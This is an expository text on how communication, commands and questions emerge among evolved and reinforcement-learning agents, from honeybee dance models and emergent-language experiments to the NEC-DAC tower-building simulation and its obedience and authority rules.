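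The agents here have no neural networks. Each of 60 colonies has a few heritable numbers that set how precisely its workers dance, how likely they are to follow a dance, how readily they dance after finding food and how far they fly. Colonies that bring in more food, after subtracting penalties for flying, dancing and paying attention, leave more offspring colonies. Workers in the first generation already dance after most of their finds, though very imprecisely, and seldom follow one another. A follower always flies in the direction it reads from the dance, so the dance has a built-in meaning, and evolution changes only how well and how often the bees use it. The bootstrap problem is mild because dancing and following both exist from the start and only need strengthening.

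In the first experiment, Chrupała varied the number and size of food patches over 54 combinations, with 50 runs of each. Precise dancing evolved when food was moderately hard to find, either in a few large patches or in many smaller ones. Hardly any worker found a patch to dance about when food was too scarce, and workers found it without help when it was plentiful. This agrees with the compass experiment, since a dance helps most when the receiver would probably fail alone and the sender has something to report.

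A patch with a radius of 150 metres, 3 km from the nest, takes up less than 6 degrees of the horizon, so a worker that sets off in a random direction and flies far enough will hit it about 1.6 per cent of the time. Even the most precise dance in the model has a scatter of about 16 degrees, and bees add further errors when they perform and read it. A follower's heading is then typically off by about 20 degrees. Its chance of hitting the patch is only about 11 per cent, but that is about seven times the chance of a worker flying in a random direction.

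The second experiment raises a new version of the bootstrap problem, because a population that already shares one code has to move to another. A sender that changes before its receivers will send them the wrong way. Chrupała let the comb tilt evolve and made steeper combs more productive, by up to 60 per cent for a vertical comb. As the comb tilts, pointing becomes less accurate for some directions and gravity becomes more useful as a reference. At 45 degrees, the gravity reference has about 71 per cent of its full strength, and pointing keeps 71 to 100 per cent of its strength, depending on where the food lies. Two other heritable numbers, which both start at zero, set how much weight workers give to gravity when they dance and when they read a dance.

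Chrupała ran the simulation under two assumptions about how bees read a dance on a sloping comb. At the best settings for each, 95 and 90 runs out of 100 ended with a mostly vertical comb and with senders and receivers both relying at least half on gravity. Foraging never collapsed during these runs. This shift depended mainly on a large benefit from vertical combs and on fairly large mutations. Mutations that pushed senders and receivers in the same direction helped, but some populations made the shift without them.

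They could cross because the codes blend. A worker that gives slightly more weight to gravity dances at a slightly different angle, and followers still arrive near the food. Chrupała concedes that blending is a generous assumption. If each bee had to use one code or the other, the rest would not have understood the early adopters of gravity. Werner and Dyer's females would face the same obstacle, since no sound is halfway between "left" and "right" unless the network's outputs and the males' responses vary smoothly.

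The switch also shows a limit of the test for commands. A dance that points at the food fixes the follower's heading by itself, so the test counts it as a command to fly that way. Under the gravity code, the same dance sends a follower in one direction in the morning and another in the afternoon, because the sun has moved. The follower's own observation now affects what it does, which the test treats as the mark of a report. Yet the follower has no more choice than before, because it uses the sun only to work out what the dance means and then has no other options to weigh. The test therefore has to separate the inputs a receiver needs to decode a signal from those that bear on whether to act on it, such as hunger or a known patch elsewhere.

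## How do agents that learn by reward come to instruct and question each other?

An agent that learns by reinforcement can drop a useless signal within its own lifetime. But its partners are also learning, so a signal that once earned a reward may stop earning one because the listener has changed.

### A channel that does nothing by itself

Researchers usually state the problem as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent observes only part of the world's state. At every step, each agent chooses an act based on what it has observed so far. The combined acts determine the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives a single reward. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) describes adding communication by giving each agent a set of messages alongside its ordinary acts. Only the ordinary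 acts affect the next state, so a message can earn a reward only by changing what a listener does. Recent theory, such as *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026), still assumes that all the agents share a reward.

The bootstrap problem arises here too, since neither agent has a reason to prefer one rule to another while the speaker's symbols and the listener's actions are still random. Once chance produces some successes, any change one agent makes changes what the other has to learn. Zubek and colleagues illustrate this with a builder who asks an assistant for stones. If one agent has adopted the word "glud" for a cube, the others have to learn it before they can work with that agent.

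Optimising both agents as a unit means that neither has to adapt to a partner that keeps changing, but the pair can still fail to learn to signal. In a model that Cope and McBurney analyse, the listener has to match its act to a situation that only the speaker can see, but the speaker can do something useful instead of signalling. Say there are four equally likely situations, the speaker's other work earns the team 0.5, and a correct act by the listener earns 1. A team that never signals averages 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, because the listener guesses correctly a quarter of the time, while a team with a perfect code averages 1. A team that always signals but gets the act right only 60 per cent of the time averages 0.6, so an optimiser that keeps the better team discards it. Signalling has to be more than 75 per cent accurate to do better than never signalling, and a code that improves in small steps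 never gets that far.

Cope and McBurney's remedy is to let the listener sometimes receive useful signals from an outside source. The listener then has a reason to respond, and the speaker can get the same response by copying those signals. In their simulations this could help both neuroevolution and reinforcement learning. Collins's forced scent trails worked in much the same way for the ants, producing followers before there were any leaders.

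Another remedy uses the listener's errors to train the speaker. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this method, called DIAL. During training, the agents exchange real numbers instead of symbols, as *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. The learning algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the listener's error, continuing back through the message into the speaker's network. After training, the program turns each number into a discrete symbol. The speaker gets far more guidance than a reward alone would provide, but only because the program has access to both networks.

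Even this doesn't guarantee that agents will develop a code. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) simulated two robot arms holding one bar. Only one arm could see the target, and at each step it sent one of four symbols to the other. When a hand-written rule chose the symbols and the arms had to learn only how to act, the pair succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average. When the sender had to learn its symbols through a DIAL-type channel, the pair succeeded 56 per cent of the time, statistically no better than the 49 per cent it managed without messages. Each figure comes from 25 training runs. Designed messages had also done better in an earlier comparison, *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), but Chauhan and Bera point out that those messages could carry more information than the learned ones, whereas their own experiment used the same four symbols for both.

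Chauhan and Bera then paired the learning sender with a listener that had already trained with the hand-written rule, and success rose to 86 per cent. They acknowledge that these runs also inherited trained movements and had twice as much training in total, so the listener may not account for the whole gain. Still, four symbols were clearly enough, and the agents could keep a working code once they had one, though they mostly failed to find one from scratch.

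### Giving another agent a goal

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave their agents a reason to instruct each other by letting one agent hold a goal that another had to carry out. The agents moved about a plane with coloured landmarks. Each private goal specified an act (go to a place, look at it, or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should perform the act. In the main experiments the agents could see the landmarks but not each other. Each also had its own randomly rotated frame of reference, so the agents had to identify a place by its landmark rather than by coordinates. At every step an agent could send one of 20 symbols to all the others or stay silent.

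In one trial with three agents, the blue agent sent three symbols, which Mordatch and Abbeel label "RED-AGENT, GREEN, LOOKAT" to match how the agents used them. The agents used different symbols for an agent and a landmark of the same colour. The order of symbols was not fixed, but "go to" usually came first, because the listener could then set off towards the middle of the landmarks before it heard which one to visit. In worlds with only one landmark or one kind of action, the agents never developed a symbol for it. Agents did not need to announce goals that they themselves had to carry out.

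All the agents shared a reward for achieving the physical goals, with a small penalty for each utterance. At the end of a trial they also earned more the better they had predicted each other's goals. To encourage them to reuse common symbols, the reward included the logarithm of each symbol's share of past use, so using a symbol with a 10 per cent share lost them about 2.3 points and one with a 1 per cent share about 4.6. Without such pressure, the 20 symbols could have supported a code with a separate symbol for each whole message. When Mordatch and Abbeel instead allowed fewer symbols from the start, training got stuck with one symbol standing for different ideas.

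Mordatch and Abbeel made the whole simulated world differentiable, so they could calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the total reward instead of relying on ordinary trial and error. All the agents ran copies of one network, so no dialects could form. With these advantages, the agents' average physical reward in tests was −0.392, compared with −0.920 for agents that could not communicate and went to the middle of the landmarks.

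"RED-AGENT, GREEN, LOOKAT" can reasonably be called a command. It specifies who should act and what to do, and the listener uses its own observations only to locate the landmark. A "go to" instruction also meets Ward's condition for directing, since the listener has to take a different path from each starting point. But agents were also rewarded for predicting goals, so the same symbols arose partly because they reveal what the sender wants, which is the function of a report. The agents also could not choose between conflicting instructions. An agent that received two performed their average, so if the instructions named different landmarks, it would end up at neither.

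### A builder that earns nothing

Mordatch and Abbeel's listeners obeyed because they shared in the reward. In *Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem*, Barde, Karch and colleagues (2021) removed this incentive. Their architect knows what to build but can only send symbols, which mean nothing at first. Their builder can move and grasp blocks on a small grid but receives no reward and doesn't know the task.

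Training alternates between two phases, and only one agent changes in each. In the first, the architect sends random symbols and learns to predict how the builder will react to each. In the second, the architect uses these predictions to search for the symbols most likely to get the structure built. The builder records what it does under this guidance, then trains a fresh network to imitate the record. Suppose the builder moves left slightly more often when it receives symbol 7. The architect will send symbol 7 when a move to the left would help, and the builder will strengthen the link by imitating its own behavior. Links that the architect never uses disappear because the builder starts with a new network each time.

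With three blocks and 18 symbols, pairs succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on each of four tasks, which ranged from grasping a block to laying blocks in a line. A builder that had trained on random symbols still succeeded 77 per cent of the time at grasping, but did much worse on the harder tasks. Barde and colleagues also trained pairs with six blocks and 72 symbols to put a block in a given place. Without further training, these pairs built more complex six-block shapes 85 per cent of the time.

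These symbols are close to pure commands, because as the code settled, the builder's actions came to depend more on the symbol than on the state of the grid. But they are basic commands, since the architect has to send one at every step and the builder never learns to work alone. The architect also has a lot of help, including a correct model of the world and a search procedure for planning ahead.

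Learned messages can also combine instruction and description. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, a flying observer saw which of four sectors held a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. The learned symbols carried roughly equal amounts of information about the sector and about the direction in which the vehicle needed to steer. Like Werner and Dyer's males, the receivers could follow only the code they had developed with. They succeeded 98 per cent of the time with their own senders but 14 per cent with senders from other runs, and relabelling the symbols recovered little of the loss.

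Several systems from 2026 train one language model to instruct others, and they too simplify the problem by keeping one side fixed. *AOrchestra* (2026) treats delegating to a sub-agent as another action the main agent can learn to choose. In *E³-Orch* (2026), only the instructing agent learns, while the agents that carry out its instructions stay frozen as part of its environment. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has a trained orchestrator that can direct up to 100 sub-agents, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which describes the training as "frozen-then-joint". Since these models can already use language, they learn when to instruct and what to ask for, as in NEC-DAC.

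It can be hard to tell which instruction led to a reward. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) notes that a sub-agent's result often arrives only after dozens of steps, and the final reward only after several sub-agents have finished. It therefore also trains the orchestrator on feedback from the sub-agents. NEC-DAC's listeners also send feedback on whether obeying helped.

### Rewarding influence

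When agents pursue separate rewards, a speaker may gain nothing from being understood. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore paid agents directly for changing what others do. For a message *m* from one agent, the influence reward *c* is

*c* = Σ over listeners of D[ *p*(*a* | *m*, *s*) ‖ *p*(*a* | *s*) ]

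Here *p*(*a* | *m*, *s*) is the probability that a listener in situation *s* performs act *a* after receiving *m*. The program computes *p*(*a* | *s*) by averaging *p*(*a* | *m*, *s*) over all the messages the speaker might have sent, weighted by how likely each one was. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. To calculate it, the program multiplies each act's *p*(*a* | *m*, *s*) by the logarithm of *p*(*a* | *m*, *s*) divided by *p*(*a* | *s*), then adds up the results. The speaker's total reward is α*e* + β*c*, where *e* is its reward from the task and α and β are weights.

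For example, suppose a speaker uses two symbols equally often. The listener goes left 90 per cent of the time after the first symbol and 10 per cent after the second, so it goes left half the time overall. Sending the first symbol earns the speaker 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the listener ignored the symbols, the speaker would earn nothing.

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games with five agents, each of which earned a point for every apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick more of them. Selfish behavior benefits the individual in both games but hurts the group. One experiment rewarded agents for influencing others through visible actions, and another rewarded them for doing so through messages. In a third, each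 agent estimated its own influence by learning to predict what the others would do. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through acts | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through acts, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

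Every version beat ordinary reward, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The agents in the first row also had no message channel, so we can't attribute all of the gain in the fourth row to the reward for influence. For a fairer comparison, Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had a channel but no influence reward. The influence agents learned faster than these and scored higher for most of training. In Cleanup, messages worked best when α was zero, so that the speaking part of the network learned from influence alone.

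A message can have this kind of influence without being a command. The formula varies the message while holding the listener's situation constant, which shows whether the message makes a difference, whereas the test for a command varies the situation while holding the message constant, to see whether the message is enough by itself to produce the act. An animat that approaches a call only when hungry would give a caller plenty of influence, even though the call is a report. The reward also doesn't depend on which act the listener performs. A speaker in Cleanup with α at zero gained as much from sending a listener to the river as from sending it away, so its messages did not arise in order to produce any particular act.

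The listeners' behaviour also suggests that the messages were reports. Listeners learned only from their own task rewards and could ignore any message that didn't help them. A speaker's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, apparently when its message mattered to the listener's next move. Across 100 training conditions in each game, the agents that others influenced most tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues conclude that the speakers were giving useful information about their own actions. They add that this may depend on repeated interactions, in which a speaker that misleads its listeners loses influence over them.

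Later work has kept the influence term but usually combines it with other aims. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), one agent sends information to a second agent, which acts on the environment. Without a reward for causal influence, the pair needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) adds training on the value of the resulting decisions, so that messages have to be beneficial as well as influential. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) argues that the original reward ignores who benefits. Its agents seek control over their own future states instead of over other agents.

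Some of this work also describes leaders and followers, though the leaders do not necessarily give commands. In the value-aware system, agents choose in order of priority, and later agents take account of messages from earlier ones. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a leader commits to an action, and each follower then does whatever serves it best. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) measures how strongly each agent's action depends on the others' states, and counts an agent as a leader if the others depend on it more than it depends on them. Such a leader need not send any signal, since its followers may just be responding to its position.

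### Learning to ask

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied a game that seems to require questions. An answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An asker cannot see the object but has to name two of its attributes in a given order, such as shape and then colour. The answerer doesn't know which two. They exchange symbols for two rounds, with the asker going first, before the asker guesses. Each agent receives a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise.

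Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects under three sets of restrictions. The agents learned to play almost perfectly with those objects under all three, but their codes and their success with the remaining objects differed greatly from one set of restrictions to another.

| Asker's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round? | Both attributes right on new objects |
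|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the agents did not develop a dialogue. The answerer used its two replies to identify the whole object, and the asker picked out the attributes it needed. The replies largely ignored what the asker sent, so the asker's symbols did not work as questions. The code also gave the agents no shared way to describe objects they had not encountered before.

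The asker had three symbols, enough for one per attribute, but it used its first symbol to show which pair of attributes it needed, regardless of order, and its second had no consistent use. The answerer had twelve symbols, enough for one per value, which gave it 144 possible sequences over two rounds to identify one of 16 combinations of values. It assigned sequences to whole combinations, so its second reply had no meaning apart from the first. The asker's first symbol was a genuine query, but the agents could not put together an answer for a new combination.

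In the last version the answerer had only four symbols, so two replies could form exactly 16 sequences, the minimum needed. It also lost its memory between rounds, so it could respond only to the object and the current question. The asker came to use one symbol for shape, another for colour and a third for style. The meaning of a reply depended on the question, so the same symbol could stand for blue after one question and triangle after another. To learn the shape and colour of a red square, the asker sent its symbol for shape, received the symbol for "square", then asked about colour and received the symbol for "red". Most failures on new objects happened because the answerer gave a wrong reply to the right question.

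The test covered only about 13 new objects, with six tasks for each. Kottur and colleagues also reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether either change would have been enough alone. It does show that success at a question-and-answer game is poor evidence of questioning. It also shows that agents may need tight limits before they develop a code whose parts they can recombine, which is a characteristic of language.

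The rules of this game fixed the turns, so the agents never had to learn whether a question was worth asking. *Ask on Demand* (2026) addresses that problem for language-model agents working in parallel. When an agent proposes a question to a peer, a small learned policy approves or blocks it. To train the policy, the researchers run the team twice from the same point, once with the question allowed and once with it blocked, and compare the results. This resembles the counterfactual in the influence reward, but it measures how much the question helps the team, not how much it changes the listener's behaviour. A gap in an agent's knowledge isn't enough to justify a question, because the answer may make no difference to the work. The language model that writes the question and uses the reply stays frozen, so the policy learns only when to ask.

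## How does an agent in the tower-building simulation decide what to do, what to say and whether to obey?

The agents in NEC-DAC, the 2006 tower-building simulation, also learn only when to use signals that already work. When an agent first sends "fetch brick 3", a friendly listener can already respond, because the program makes the listener more likely to fetch that brick. Werner and Dyer's animats had to wait for chance to connect a sound with a movement. NEC-DAC's agents skip that stage, but they have to learn when a command is worth giving and what to do when no command comes.

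The name stands for Neurally Encoded Culture, Distributed Autonomous Communicators. Each agent has its own neural controller. A group of agents develops shared behaviour, which *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* compares to a culture.

### Two tribes and five kinds of brick

Two tribes of ten agents share a world 2,048 units wide, where they build towers and can fight each other. The agents have to stack bricks numbered 1 to 5 in order. If a tower consists of bricks 1 and 2, brick 3 has to come next, so a builder needs to know how high the tower is and where to find the right brick.

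An agent can see up to 256 units away and hear up to 512. If the world is square, an agent well away from the edges sees about 5 per cent of it and can hear signals from about 20 per cent. If its nine tribe mates were scattered at random, it would have on average 0.4 of them in sight and 1.8 within earshot. The real numbers will be higher whenever agents gather around a tower.

Agents can hear farther than they can see, so they have something to tell each other. Three-quarters of the area within earshot is out of sight, so a caller often reaches listeners it cannot see. When two agents are 256 units apart, about 61 per cent of the area that one can see is out of the other's sight, and when they are 512 apart they see none of the same ground. Most pairs that can hear each other meet MacLennan's condition for useful communication, which is that some agents perceive what would help others who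 cannot perceive it.

### One think cycle

Each agent repeats a "think cycle". Its action network first chooses an act, and then a separate signal network chooses a signal. The signal network receives the chosen act as one of its inputs, so what an agent says can depend on what it is about to do. For example, an agent that has just decided to fetch brick 3 could learn to call for brick 4 instead of sending a second agent after brick 3. The signal can't affect the act in the same cycle, because the action network finishes before the signal network starts.

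Splitting the decision also keeps the networks small. There are 12 acts, including waiting, and 18 signals, including silence. A single network with one output for every pair of act and signal would need 12 × 18 = 216 outputs, while one network for acts and another for signals need 12 + 18 = 30 in total.

A typical network has 66 inputs, 59 hidden units and 23 outputs. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 66 × 59 + 59 × 23 = 5,251 connections, each with its own weight. In the signal network, 18 of the 23 outputs stand for signals. The other five are memory registers, which carry numbers from one think cycle to the next, much as recurrent connections do.

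Williams tested some of these components separately. The version with memory registers won 17 of 18 trials. If the registers made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about once in 14,000 sets of 18 trials. Memory could have helped in several ways, such as by letting an agent remember where it saw a brick or what it last signalled, but the number of wins doesn't show which ones mattered.

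Probabilistic choice won nine trials out of nine, which would happen by chance once in 512 attempts. Under this rule, an act that receives 10 per cent of the action network's total output has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen next. An agent that always took the act with the strongest output would do the same thing every time it met the same situation, until learning changed its weights, and might never find that its second choice was better. Probabilistic choice keeps the agent trying alternatives and also affects how it responds to commands.

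### What the agents can signal

The signal network chooses among these 18 options:

| Signal | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command to perform an act | 11 | "Fetch brick 3" |
| Location of a brick | 5 | "Brick 3 location" |
| Height of the tower | 1 | "Tower height" |
| Silence | 1 | No signal |

There is a command for every act except waiting. After an agent carries out a command, the program automatically sends a feedback signal on the agent's behalf, so these signals are not among the 18.

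An untrained network that gave all 18 options an equal chance would send a command 61 per cent of the time and stay silent less than 6 per cent. A tribe whose agents constantly command each other may therefore have learned nothing. To show learning, the mix of signals must change, or agents must send particular signals in the situations where they help.

The command "Fetch brick 3" makes a listener more likely to fetch the brick but carries no information about where it is. The signal "brick 3 location" gives the brick's position without favouring any particular act. An agent that learns where brick 3 is might fetch it, leave it for a nearer tribe mate, or ignore it because the tower needs brick 2 first.

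It is less clear who learns the location, because *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* describes these signals in two incompatible ways. Where the paper introduces the signals, and in some of its later discussion of results, the sender gives information to its listeners, so "brick 3 location" is a report. In its account of what agents can sense, a table of the signals' effects and the appendix, the paper calls the same signals queries, so the sender is asking where brick 3 is. The tower-height signal has the same ambiguity.

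If the location signal is a report, an agent should send it when it knows where the brick is, but if it is a query, the agent should send it when it doesn't know. A high count of these signals in a trained tribe could therefore mean either that its members are sharing what they have found or that they often lack information.

On either reading, the programmer has fixed the exchange. The agents don't have to learn what "brick 3 location" means or, if it is a query, how to answer it. That removes most of the difficulty of questioning. In the game of the builder and the scout, only one in 2,048 combinations of rules was perfect. If a programmer fixes how the scout answers and how the builder uses the answer, only the builder's four rules for asking are left, and one of them is perfect. So even if NEC-DAC's agents do ask questions, they show only that agents can learn when to ask, which is much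 easier than inventing a question.

### The obedience multiplier

When an agent hears a command, the program first applies the tribe's *authority* rule, which determines whose commands can influence whom. If the rule allows the command, the program multiplies the agent's output for the commanded act by the *obedience multiplier*. It then rescales all the outputs so that they again add up to 100 per cent, and the agent makes its probabilistic choice as usual.

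Take a listener whose action network gives "fetch brick 3" a 10 per cent share, and let the multiplier be 6. The fetching output rises from 0.1 to 0.6, while the other acts still add up to 0.9. The new total is 1.5, so fetching now has a share of 0.6 / 1.5, or 40 per cent. In general, an act with share *p* and a multiplier *k* ends up with a share of

*kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

The command multiplies the odds of the act by *k*. In the example, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9. How much this changes the listener's behaviour depends on what the listener was already inclined to do:

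| Share before the command | Share after the command (multiplier of 6) | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 6% | 5 |
| 10% | 40% | 30 |
| 30% | 72% | 42 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

A command raises an act's probability most when the listener is already considering the act but would probably not choose it. It adds little if the listener was going to perform the act anyway, and almost nothing if the listener's network gives the act a probability near zero. A larger multiplier makes agents more compliant, but an agent can still refuse as long as any other act has some probability. Raising an act's probability from 10 per cent to 90 per cent would take a multiplier of 81.

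The listener's own network can therefore lead it to refuse. If the listener is carrying a different brick, or an enemy is near, the network may give fetching such a small share that even a sixfold increase leaves it unlikely. Williams prints a record of commands that agents heard, including some they did not obey.

Because agents choose probabilistically, a listener in a given situation obeys some of the time. If agents always took the act with the strongest output, the same multiplier would make the listener either always obey or never obey in that situation. For example, a listener that gave fetching a probability of 10 per cent would always obey a command to fetch if no other act had more than 60 per cent, and never if one did.

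The test that distinguishes commands from reports holds the signal constant and varies everything else the receiver senses. Because listeners in NEC-DAC can refuse, their acts change with their circumstances even when the command stays the same. Applied strictly, the test would count "fetch brick 3" as a report, although its programmed function is to make the listener fetch brick 3. For agents that choose by chance, the test should instead check whether the signal makes the same act more likely in every situation. "Fetch brick 3" always makes the listener more likely to fetch brick 3, even if only slightly. A report of where brick 3 is would make the listener more likely to fetch it when the tower needs it, but might make some other act more likely when the tower doesn't.

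The multiplier also prevents commands from blending, which happened with Mordatch and Abbeel's agents. In NEC-DAC's C program, incoming commands wait in a queue, and each one favours a whole act. A listener with two conflicting commands may carry out either or neither, but it won't walk to a point halfway between two bricks.

### Learning which acts pay

Agents learn by reinforcement throughout a run, from rewards of 10, 1 and −1. A reward often depends on choices that an agent made several cycles before, so the program also gives those choices credit for the reward, multiplied by 0.75 for each cycle that has passed. A reward of 10 counts as 7.5 one cycle earlier, about 5.6 two cycles earlier and about 1 eight cycles earlier. An agent that has learned accurate values will therefore prefer an immediate reward of 1 to a reward of 10 that takes more than eight cycles to earn.

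The usual way to spread credit like this is to have the network estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward that an agent can expect after performing act *a* in situation *s*. After each act, the program compares the estimate with a target and changes the weights to bring the estimate closer to it. Williams calls the method Q-learning, but the update rule in the dissertation is that of a related method, SARSA. The two have different targets:

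SARSA: *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

Here *r* is the reward, γ is the discount and *s*′ is the next situation. In SARSA, *a*′ is the act the agent performs next. The name lists the five things the rule uses: state, action, reward, state, action. In Q-learning, "max" is the highest estimate among all the acts available in the next situation, whichever one the agent then performs. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) writes both rules as a single formula in which only this term differs.

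The difference changes what agents learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to walk past a cliff and sometimes takes a random step. Q-learning finds the route that would be best if the agent took no more random steps, and the agent sometimes falls off while learning. SARSA accounts for the random steps and learns a safer route further from the edge.

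Commands can also make an agent depart from its own best choice, and SARSA accounts for this too. Suppose that in the next situation an agent can either fetch a brick, with an estimated value of 8, or wait, with a value of 2, and that there is no immediate reward. Without commands, it fetches 10 per cent of the time, so the average value of its next act is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6, and the SARSA target averages 0.75 × 2.6 = 1.95. If a tribe mate reliably commands it to fetch and the multiplier is 6, it fetches 40 per cent of the time, and the target averages 0.75 × 4.4 = 3.3. Under SARSA, an agent can therefore learn that a situation is worth more when someone there gives good orders. The Q-learning target is 0.75 × 8 = 6 in both cases.

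The program seems to follow neither SARSA nor Q-learning. Both rules require a term for the value of the next situation, and the training step in the C code has none. Without that term, an early choice can gain credit only from later rewards, discounted for the delay. Estimates based on rewards the agent received would still reflect what it actually does, commands included, so in this respect they would be closer to SARSA than to Q-learning. Anyone repeating the experiments will have to choose between the printed rule and the code, which may give different results.

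None of these versions guarantees that the agents will find the best behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Q-learning converges to the best values under standard assumptions, including a separate table entry for every combination of situation and act, enough exploration, and a world where the probabilities of outcomes stay fixed. NEC-DAC instead stores its estimates in a network, so changing the estimate for one situation also affects others. From any one agent's point of view, the probabilities also keep changing, because the other nineteen agents are learning too.

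### From "fetch brick 3" to feedback

Rewards for building can teach an agent to build, but a caller also needs to learn whether its commands help. The caller may be far from the brick by the time a listener picks it up, and it can see only a quarter of the area in which its commands can be heard. NEC-DAC solves this with *feedback signals*, messages in which an agent that has obeyed a command reports whether obeying was worthwhile.

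Suppose a tower has two bricks, and agent A is near it. A's action network chooses to wait. Its signal network takes that choice as one of its inputs and chooses the command "fetch brick 3". Agent B, a tribe mate 400 units away, is too far for A to see but close enough to hear the command, which joins B's queue. The authority rule allows A to influence B. B's action network gives fetching brick 3 a probability of 10 per cent, and the multiplier raises this to 40 per cent. B chooses at random using the adjusted probabilities, happens to pick fetching, and earns a reward for it.

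That reward trains B's action network, so B becomes more likely to fetch brick 3 in similar situations, even if nobody tells it to. The command can therefore become unnecessary over time. B also sends feedback that "fetch brick 3" led to a reward. This feedback trains every friendly agent within earshot of B to give that command, including A, if it is still in range, and agent C, which was standing near B but had said nothing.

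One success can therefore train up to nine tribe mates at once, even if they never heard the caller. This can quickly spread a signalling habit through a tribe, which gives some support to the comparison with culture. But feedback goes to the agents near the one that obeyed, so the agent that gave the order may miss it. If A has moved out of range, C learns from A's command but A doesn't.

The program sends the feedback and carries out the training, so no agent can withhold feedback, falsify it or doubt it. Like a report, feedback contains information about how a command turned out, but the tribe mates who receive it cannot choose how to respond, unlike the listeners of Jaques and colleagues.

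Feedback can also give commands too much credit. In the C code, an agent sends feedback whenever it chooses the act someone commanded, and the program doesn't check whether the command made any difference. If a listener would fetch 10 per cent of the time without a command, a multiplier of 6 raises that to 40 per cent, so a quarter of those fetches would have happened anyway. If it would already fetch 90 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of the fetches would have happened anyway, yet the command gets the same feedback each time.

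This biases callers towards ordering agents to do what they were going to do anyway. If fetching is equally rewarding in each case, a command to the 90 per cent listener brings positive feedback 98 times out of 100, and a command to the 30 per cent listener 72 times. But the first command adds only 8 fetches per hundred, while the second adds 42. A caller that learns from feedback alone will favour the first. Listeners that refuse give no feedback, so a command that everyone ignores gets none.

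The counterfactual comparisons in the influence reward and in *Ask on Demand* avoid this problem. NEC-DAC could easily have made a similar correction, because the program has the commanded act's share from both before and after it applies the multiplier. Without such a correction, frequent obedience and good feedback are weak evidence that commands help a tribe.

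## Does a group do better when its members can command, and who should command whom?

Williams tested more directly whether commands help a tribe by giving tribes different authority rules and making them compete. He compared five rules:

| Rule | Who can command whom |
|---|---|
| No authority | No animat can command another |
| Everyone commands | Every animat can command all its tribe mates |
| Age | An animat can command younger tribe mates |
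| Merit | An animat can command tribe mates with lower scores |
| Age and merit | An animat can command tribe mates that are both younger and lower-scoring |

The rules apply only to commands. The signals for brick locations and tower height work in every tribe, so animats without authority can still exchange information. Each command goes to the nearest tribe mate, not to one the caller chooses, and has no effect if the caller has no authority over that animat.

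Age matters because the members of a tribe keep changing. Each animat lives for 200,000 simulated seconds and makes about 100,000 decisions. The program staggers the animats' ages so that one of the ten dies every 20,000 seconds and is replaced by a newcomer that has random weights and inherits nothing. Under the age rule, the newcomer can receive commands from nine elders at first, from eight after the oldest dies, and so on until it is the oldest and receives commands from none.

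The merit rule is similar to the age rule because an animat's score is its total since birth, and older animats have usually had more time to build one up. The two rankings still differ because a few animats score far more than the rest and can overtake older ones while young.

### Contests between tribes

Each contest lasted a million seconds, long enough for a tribe to replace all its members five times. Each tribe could use about half the signals, chosen at random. Williams scaled the two tribes' scores to add up to 1,000.

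| Contest | Wins | Average scores | p-value in the dissertation | p-value counting each contest once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority v. everyone commands | 3–18 | 395–605 | 0.000007 | 0.002 |
| No authority v. age | 1–19 | 362–638 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Everyone commands v. merit | 15–3 | 584–416 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Age v. everyone commands | 17–7 | 579–421 | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
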